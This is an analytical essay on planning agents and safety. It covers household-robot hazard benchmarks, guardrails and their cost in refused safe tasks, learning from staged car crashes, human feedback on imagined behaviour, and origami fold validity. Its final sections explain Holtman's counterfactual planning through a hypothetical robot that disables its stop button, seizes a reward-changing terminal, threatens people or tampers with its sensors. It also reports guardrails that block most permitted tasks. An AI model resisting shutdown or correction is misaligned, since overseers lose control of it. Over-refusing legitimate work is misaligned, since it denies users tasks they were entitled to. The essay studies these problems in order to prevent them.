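If an agent becomes a better planner without noticing more dangers, it will do more harm. If α, the share of dangers it notices, stays at 25%, raising θ, its planning success rate, from 50% to 80% raises the share of hazardous tasks it completes from 37.5% to 60%. Yin and colleagues found something close to this when they compared GPT-4 with three open models. The models differed in how many safe tasks they completed, but their average rates of refusal and deliberate failure on the detailed hazardous tasks differed by less than 3%.

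*RoboSafe* (2025), a later study using the same tasks, reports an execution success rate, which measures how often an agent's plan succeeds, and treats a high rate as good on safe tasks and bad on hazardous ones. Three agents using GPT-4o scored 96% on safe tasks and 84% on hazardous ones. A tool that repaired the impossible steps in the hazardous plans that failed would make the agents more capable and more harmful.

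Better planning did help when the instruction included a safety requirement, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. Yin and colleagues combined parts of several agent designs and raised the share of long tasks completed safely from 50% to 84%. That leaves at most 16% completed unsafely, compared with 23% before. The combined agent was no better at refusing or avoiding dangerous instructions.

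### Writing hazards as preconditions

A defender of the feasibility approach could reply that these simulators have incomplete preconditions. If "there is no metal inside" were a precondition for turning on the microwave, the plan with the spoon would be infeasible, and a feasibility filter would remove it.

This works in principle. Let F(s) be the set of actions whose ordinary preconditions hold in state s, and let H(s) be the set of actions that cause a listed hazard in that state. The planner can then choose from F(s) with H(s) removed. The hazards in CAPSafe would be easy to write in this form, because each one consists of an action and the conditions that make it dangerous. Control engineers do much the same when they put hazards into a planner's constraints.

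But the robot needs a source for the extra preconditions. It can discover an ordinary precondition when an action fails, such as trying to open a locked door. A microwave with a spoon in it still turns on, so the robot can't learn that the spoon is a problem from a record of which actions worked. Someone has to label the sparks as harm, unless the robot refuses everything it hasn't seen before.

Many hazards also depend on what happens later. Leaving the stove on by mistake is a failure to act, so there is no action to attach a precondition to. About three quarters of the risks in IS-Bench, and seven of the twelve hazards in an average CAPSafe scene, concern something the agent must put right afterward. A programmer could make "the stove is off" a precondition for declaring the task finished, but the robot could still leave the stove on for an hour before then.

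RoboSafe deals with this by using rules about the order and timing of actions. A rule might require the robot to take the fork out of the microwave before turning it on, to turn off the stove within a set number of steps, or to follow one action immediately with another. When the robot is about to break one of these rules, RoboSafe inserts the missing action into the plan. A language model also uses past examples to write rules for the current scene, and a program blocks the next action if that action would break one of them.

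### What the checks cost

The RoboSafe study compares several such guardrails on 300 detailed hazardous tasks and a set of safe ones. The figures below are averages over three agents.

| Guardrail | Hazardous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| Poex (safety rules in the agent's prompt) | 75% | 39% |
| AgentSpec (rules written by people) | 66% | 91% |
| ThinkSafe (a model judges each action) | 8% | 24% |
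| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% |

Fixed rules barely reduced the completion of safe tasks, but they missed most of the hazards. ThinkSafe caught nearly all of the hazards, but it also prevented the agents from completing three quarters of the safe tasks. RoboSafe stopped slightly more hazardous tasks than ThinkSafe and lowered the completion rate on safe tasks by about seven percentage points. Its eight starting examples came from a part of SafeAgentBench set aside for training, which gave it some help. On long tasks with hidden timing hazards, RoboSafe raised the share of safe plans, but only from 10% to 37%.

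Asking a model to be more careful can also make it complete fewer tasks. In IS-Bench, instructing GPT-4o to list the risks before planning cut the share of tasks it completed from 81% to 54% and left its safe success rate unchanged. In CAPSafe, having GPT-5 mini review its plan reduced hazards, but the model completed so many fewer tasks that its safe success rate fell from 53% to 48%.

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trains a small, separate model to identify any hazard from an image of the scene and a proposed action. People judged about 86% of cases correctly on a balanced sample of the paper's real photographs, while no model exceeded 60% on the full set of 329. General-purpose models tended to flag harmless cases as dangerous, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 83% of them.

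Choi and colleagues also tested their model on steps from IS-Bench. The larger version gave no warning on 61.5% of the safe steps, compared with 42.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They don't report how many tasks an agent would complete with it. If its errors were independent and every warning stopped the robot, the robot would finish a plan of five safe steps only about 9% of the time. But the warning includes an explanation, so the agent might be able to respond to it and carry on.

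A model that checks one action at a time can miss dangers that build up over several steps. Turning on a burner and putting napkins beside a cold stove may each be safe, but doing the first and then the second can start a fire. In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to judge a whole plan before the robot starts. It judged 87% of 1,992 test plans correctly, compared with about 80% for two newer general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

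Chen and colleagues don't measure completed tasks either, but their scores imply how many safe plans the model would reject. The model caught about 88% of the unsafe plans and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. GPT-5.5 missed about a third of the unsafe plans, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged about a quarter of the safe ones.

The new model did much worse on 100 plans chosen so that every step looked safe by itself. It classified 67 of them correctly. Its scores imply that it caught 44 of the 50 dangerous plans but also rejected 27 of the 50 safe ones.

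### Feasibility or safety knowledge?

None of these studies compared harm with and without a precondition check. Several changed what the agent knew about hazards while its ability to complete tasks stayed about the same, and this made a large difference.

The clearest case is Gemini 3 Pro in CAPSafe. It completed 93% or 94% of the tasks with each of four prompts, but its safe success rate was 36% with the basic prompt, 58% with examples of safe plans, 67% with written guidelines and 76% with both. Since Gemini already completed nearly all the tasks with the basic prompt, feasibility can't explain the safety improvement.

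Lu and colleagues found much the same when they told agents exactly which safety conditions to meet. GPT-4o's task completion rate fell from 81% to 76%, but its safe success rate rose from 34% to 67.5%. It met 94% of the conditions that had to hold before a risky step, up from 17%. Language models also did very badly on *SAPO*, a benchmark that covers both physical feasibility and safety, when the safety constraints were implicit.

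The information has to be right, too. The agents that Choi and colleagues tested chose the right remedy 90.4% of the time when a guardrail correctly identified both the hazard and the type of risk, but only 28.4% of the time when it got both wrong. Some of this difference may arise because harder scenes confuse both the guardrail and the agent.

The gain from RoboSafe probably also comes from safety knowledge. Its rules work like preconditions, but a rule about forks in microwaves prevents harm because it describes a danger rather than what the robot can do. Writing the danger as a precondition still helps in practice, because it lets a program enforce the rule at every step. A model that is only given the guidelines may stop following them halfway through a long plan.

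An agent also needs some planning skill to use safety guidance. In CAPSafe, written guidelines almost doubled Gemini's safe success rate but made no difference to Qwen3-4B's, which stayed at 12%. Examples of safe plans raised Qwen3-4B's rate to 20%. It still completed fewer than a third of the tasks, so its safe success rate could not rise much further unless it became a better planner.

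## Imagining failures in order to avoid them

In the household tests, language models planned more safely after being told about the hazards. An agent can also learn about a hazard by imagining it, just as a driver might slow down beside an ice cream van after picturing a child running into the road. One objection to the safety claim is therefore that an agent that imagines only plans that work may not foresee failures.

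The objection can refer to three practices. An agent can imagine harmful actions, such as driving into the car ahead, which is compatible with the safety claim because those actions are feasible. It can also train on examples of impossible actions to learn to recognize them. Finally, it can plan in a model that its designers have deliberately made false, which conflicts with the claim much more directly.

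### Crashing on purpose

The world model of a self-driving car often learns from recordings of competent driving, which contain few crashes. Qu and colleagues designed SAFER to learn from crashes that other driving programs cause in a simulator. A skilled driving program, the expert, drove for about 280 hours. Thirteen less-trained programs drove for about as long, with random errors added to their steering, throttle and braking. In a smaller set of recordings, a script made the expert wait when it should have gone, or brake late for a hazard. The script delayed braking only if the expert could still stop in time.

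The recordings contain 30,566 collisions, 28,629 of them caused by the less-trained programs. For every moment of driving, the recordings also include the action the expert would have taken and the expert's estimate of how much reward a good driver could still earn. The world model can therefore learn what a mistake leads to, while another part of the system learns how to recover from it.

A small network, the risk head, uses the imagined states to estimate the probability that a collision has happened by each step of a plan. Ten times a second, the planner compares 270 plans, each covering the next 1.6 seconds in 16 steps. It scores each plan as

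predicted return − 50 × average collision probability,

where the average is over the 16 steps. A collision counts from the step at which it happens to the end of the plan. One that the network predicts with certainty at the first step therefore costs 50 points, about as much as a good plan earns, while one at the last step costs only about 3.

In one recording, a driver accelerated toward a vehicle ahead and hit it 1.6 seconds later. Starting from the same situation, the planner gave the driver's actions a score of 38.2 and its own plan to brake a score of 48.5. To make this comparison, it had to imagine the crash. A feasibility filter would have kept the crash among the options, since a car can drive into another one.

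Drivers often brake hard in dangerous situations, so the risk head could have wrongly learned from the recordings to associate braking with a higher risk of a crash. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues paired each recorded sequence of actions with a copy that braked harder, and penalized the risk head during training whenever it rated the copy as riskier. This correction is only a rule of thumb. In a second simulator, the other cars replay recorded movements and don't react, so braking can cause a rear-end collision. Qu and colleagues switched the correction off there while the system was learning from its own driving.

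### How much the crashes helped

Qu and colleagues tested several versions of the system on 76 simulated routes, driving each route three times. Each row of the table adds something to the row above, except that the first version doesn't plan and only imitates the expert.

| Version | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Routes completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
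| Imitation of the expert | 19.5 | 27.9 | 38.6% |
| Planner without a collision penalty | 20.6 | 31.7 | 38.2% |
| Collision penalty added | 12.7 | 28.3 | 50.4% |
| A million steps of its own driving added | 8.8 | 20.6 | 57.5% |
| Retrained with more staged failures | 5.5 | 16.0 | 61.8% |

The collision penalty reduced pedestrian collisions by more than a third. The penalty depends on recorded crashes, because the risk head learns from them. But every version in the table, including the two without a penalty, trained on the staged failures, so the table doesn't show how the system would have done without training on those failures.

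The last row comes closest to testing whether the failures themselves help. Pedestrian collisions were relatively rare in the original recordings, so Qu and colleagues added 6.5 million steps of driving, including some in which pedestrians stepped in front of the car. The new recordings contained about 14,000 more collisions. After retraining, pedestrian collisions fell by 38% and vehicle collisions by 22%. The new data targeted pedestrian collisions, so the larger drop in these suggests that the failures helped. However, the researchers didn't try adding the same amount of uneventful driving (the test of UNISafe's success-only filter had a similar gap), and they trained only one system of each kind. The retrained car was also more cautious, getting stuck in 11.0% of runs instead of 6.6%.

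The data may matter more than SAFER's way of planning. Qu and colleagues trained DreamerV3, a successor to the DreamerV2 agent from the Atari test, on the same recordings without the expert's labels. DreamerV3 had 1.1 pedestrian collisions and 17.1 vehicle collisions per 100 kilometers, and its overall driving score did not differ significantly from SAFER's. But examples of failure are not enough on their own, since another agent, TD-MPC2, got stuck in 53% of its runs after learning from the same recordings.

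The risk head was also much better at predicting other drivers' crashes than the finished system's own. In a test on recorded collisions, it estimated the probability of a crash at above 50% in at least 95% of cases from one second before impact onward, and it raised no false alarms in 4,500 decisions during uneventful driving. These recordings came from its training data. The finished system had 68 collisions while moving. In the last 1.6 seconds before impact, the estimate rose above 50% for only 4% of the collisions with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians.

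Part of this difference is a selection effect. The planner avoids the crashes it can predict, so most of the remaining crashes are ones it can't predict. This is the optimizer's curse again, in estimates of risk. It may also explain why SAFER needed training with its own planner after learning from other drivers' mistakes. That training took place in simulation, where the car could crash without hurting anyone.

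In the second simulator, CurricuVLM crashed less often than SAFER when the test program added an opponent that tried to cause a collision. CurricuVLM, which trains on dangerous situations chosen to challenge its current policy, crashed in 25.1% of runs, compared with 31.4% for SAFER.

### Asking people about things that haven't happened

SAFER's simulator records a collision automatically, but for many tasks only a person can say whether an outcome is bad. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method in which people judge imagined behavior. The agent can then learn that something is unsafe without doing it.

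The method trains a world model on recorded behavior, then uses it to produce short imagined sequences. A person labels each step in these sequences as good, neutral or unsafe. Several networks learn to predict the labels, and the agent plans using the average of their predictions as its reward.

Labeling takes the person's time, so ReQueST searches for sequences worth asking about. It shows the person sequences for which the networks predict different labels, and sequences the networks rate as very good, because labeling these can expose mistakes before a planner exploits them. It also shows sequences the networks rate as very bad and ones unlike anything the person has labeled before.

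In the Car Racing video game, Reddy and colleagues left out each kind of sequence in turn. Leaving out the very bad ones hurt the agent's score most. These sequences showed the car leaving the road as quickly as possible, which rarely happens by accident. Only the imagined failures change in this comparison, so it is more direct evidence of their value than SAFER's table. The failures were also feasible, because the researchers required every sequence to follow the world model's predictions.

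### Realistic or informative

That requirement is one end of a setting in ReQueST. To choose an imagined sequence τ, the method maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) measures how informative the sequence should be, p(τ) is its probability according to the world model, and λ controls how much realism counts. At λ = 0, the method may produce sequences that the model considers impossible. Reddy and colleagues write λ = ∞ for the other extreme, where each state has to be the one that the model predicts from the state and action before it.

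The best value of λ depended on the task. In Car Racing, λ = ∞ worked best. Reddy and colleagues point out that the agent was tested in the same kind of situations it had trained on, and that unrealistic images can be hard to label. An intermediate value worked best for recognizing handwritten digits missing from the original training set.

In a third task, the agent moved around a square map with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite corner. The agent started near the goal in training and near the trap in the test. Methods limited to feedback on places the agent had visited never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST, with λ = 0, learned to recognize every unsafe state in the evaluation data, and its agent never entered the trap.

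Only the movement in these sequences was impossible. The agent could move at most a hundredth of the map's width in one step, but ReQueST showed it jumping from its starting point to anywhere on the map. The trap was reachable, and the person only had to say whether being there was bad. Restricting the questions to feasible single steps would have prevented the agent from learning about a real danger. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to produce this result, so it shows that impossible sequences can help but not how often they do.

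These results also come from favorable conditions. A program with access to the correct answers replaced the person. In the trap task, the researchers wrote the world model by hand, so the agent didn't have to explore to learn it. When testing started from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods, and sometimes worse.

In harder tasks, collecting data for the world model can itself be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues mostly used random behavior, which may lead to unsafe states. They suggest learning from safe demonstrations instead. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) did so in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, using a game where the agent collects objects in a three-dimensional world. Human contractors provided both the demonstrations and the judgments. The resulting agent showed about a tenth as much unsafe behavior as one trained by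 standard reinforcement learning. A world model that learns only from safe demonstrations has little information about unsafe behavior, so the method may work less well where accidents are harder to predict from ordinary movement.

### Learning from impossible folds

ReQueST used impossible movements in its questions about real places. An agent can also study impossible actions to learn to recognize them, as in *Learn2Fold* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which applies this to origami. Some folds are impossible because the paper would have to pass through itself, and one wrong fold can make every later step impossible.

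Their system plans one fold at a time. A language model proposes eight folds, and a program that applies the rules of geometry discards the invalid ones. A learned world model then predicts what each remaining fold would do to the paper and how likely each crease is to break a rule. The system chooses a fold by combining the language model's preference, the predicted progress toward the finished shape and the predicted risk of breaking a rule.

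Huang and colleagues trained the world model on about 76,000 folding steps. They made some of these by slightly altering correct folds, so the data include both folds that barely work and folds that narrowly fail. They compared the system with and without its main parts, but they didn't train a version without the invalid folds. "Unfamiliar" patterns are ones held out of training.

| System | Valid steps, familiar patterns | Shapes completed, familiar patterns | Valid steps, unfamiliar patterns | Shapes completed, unfamiliar patterns |
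|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 70.8% | 22.2% | 47.6% | 20.7% |
| With world model | 54.2% | 25.0% | 32.3% | 17.8% |
| With world model and rule checker | 64.2% | 33.3% | 41.2% | 27.7% |

Adding the world model alone made the system choose more invalid folds, even though the model had been trained on invalid folds and the score penalized them. Huang and colleagues think the model favored progress toward the finished shape over the validity of the next fold. Model exploitation could produce the same pattern. Adding the checker reversed part of the increase in invalid folds and gave the highest completion rates.

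The results have standard deviations of about 30 to 55 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. It is also unclear why some of the full system's steps are invalid, given that the checker discards invalid folds before the choice. The measure may include proposals that the checker rejected.

*VIDEAS* provides better evidence about the training data itself. Leaving failures out of that data halved the best model's score on faulty robot programs. Both studies concern whether a plan works, not whether it does harm. In the paper-folding tasks, for example, a mistake only ruins the sheet.

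### A world where the stop button does nothing

In these examples, the designers still want the planner's predictions to be accurate. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) instead proposes giving a planner a model that is wrong in a carefully chosen way. He is concerned with what hypothetical AI systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving might do if their goals are slightly wrong. People would want to be able to stop such a system, but a good planner may notice that being stopped would prevent it from reaching its goal.

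Suppose a kitchen robot gets one point for each plate it washes. It can wash 10 plates an hour for 10 hours, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its stop button after five hours. The robot could spend the first hour disabling the button.

If the robot leaves the button alone, it will wash 50 or 100 plates, an average of 75. If it disables the button, it will wash 90. A planner with an accurate model will therefore disable the button. Holtman's planner uses a model in which the robot keeps working even if someone presses the button.

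| Plan | Expected plates, accurate model | Expected plates, false model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 75 | 100 |
| Disable the button first | 90 | 90 |

Under the false model, disabling the button only wastes an hour, so the robot starts washing plates. The real button still works because a separate part of the software checks it and, when it is pressed, replaces the planner's actions with doing nothing. The robot doesn't interfere with the button because its planner predicts the future incorrectly.

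A feasibility filter would undo this and make the robot less safe in this case. The robot can wash a plate only if nobody has pressed the stop button. If it tracked this precondition accurately, it would discover that its plans depend on the button, and disabling the button would again look worthwhile.

Holtman applies the same idea to a terminal that people use to correct an agent's reward function. Suppose the agent currently gets one point for each paperclip. It can make 10 paperclips, or it can try to use the terminal to switch to a new reward function that gives it 10^10,000 points per step. If the agent plans with an accurate model, even a 1% chance of success makes the second plan look far better. Holtman's planner instead scores the whole imagined future with the current reward function, as if nothing typed into the terminal could change it, so typing in a new function earns no points.

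### What the false model doesn't prevent

The false model removes only the agent's direct reason to interfere with the button, and Holtman describes several indirect ones. For example, an agent might plan to threaten people into helping it make paperclips. In its imagined world, the button has no effect on the agent, but the people may still believe the button works and try to press it instead of giving in. Blocking access to the button would then make the threat more effective.

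The agent might also take equipment apart for its materials. Holtman notes that the terminal could be a handy source of scrap metal, and suggests putting it far from the factory and keeping a cheaper supply of metal nearby. The agent could also damage a safety mechanism by accident, because of an error in its learned model or a random action it takes to explore.

Another danger is that the agent could tamper with its own sensors or computer. Holtman suggests capping the reward and surrounding the equipment with alarms that carry a large penalty. If the agent could gain at most B by tampering, and the penalty for setting off an alarm is 200B, then even with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarm, the expected penalty is 1% × 200B = 2B, which is more than it could gain. But this works only if the agent's model represents the alarms correctly and doesn't greatly underestimate the chance of setting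 them off.

Finally, the agent might build a second machine to help with its work. The agent has no reason to give that machine a stop button, so pressing the agent's own button might not stop it. Holtman says the general problem of stopping such machines is unsolved. His designs also don't address ordinary prediction errors, so a robot that ignores its stop button when it imagines the future can still wrongly predict that it can take a bowl from a locked cabinet.

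### Restricting training and restricting choice

A defender of the safety claim can reply that an agent may learn from failures and still choose only among feasible plans. The defender then gives up the restriction on training, which lets the world model, the filter or the policy learn only from things that can happen, but keeps the restriction on choice, so the planner still compares only plans it could carry out.

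Learn2Fold works in this way. Its world model trains on invalid folds, and its rule checker removes them from the options before the system chooses. The evaluator in the lava game also trained on impossible targets so that it could reject them. In both cases, training on impossible examples either enables the restriction on choice or provides a backup for it. A filter will let some impossible plans through, and a world model trained on failed attempts may predict that those plans will fail.

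The reply also explains why impossible states help some agents and harm others: the effect depends on whether the agent learns the right thing from them or takes them for something that could really happen. In the Dyna experiments, the agent treated imaginary states as real and learned false values from them. The origami training data, however, label invalid folds as invalid, and in ReQueST a person judges the place where the agent lands after an impossible jump. Filtering impossible examples out of training is therefore a reasonable precaution when nobody can label them, but it discards useful information when somebody can.

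SAFER fits the reply too, but restricting choice to feasible plans does little in its case, because the car could carry out the plans that end in a crash. Learning from other drivers' failures also left gaps that the car's own planner then found.

Holtman's proposal doesn't fit the reply, because the falsehood is in the model the planner uses to choose. His planner has to compare futures in which it keeps working after someone presses its stop button, and a restriction on choice would remove those futures. A designer could combine the two ideas by having the filter check every precondition except the stop button. The robot would then reject a plan that goes through a locked cabinet but still have no reason to guard its stop button. The designer would also have to find every other fact that could reveal the button's effect, such as a record of past shifts that ended early, and keep the planner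 from using it.
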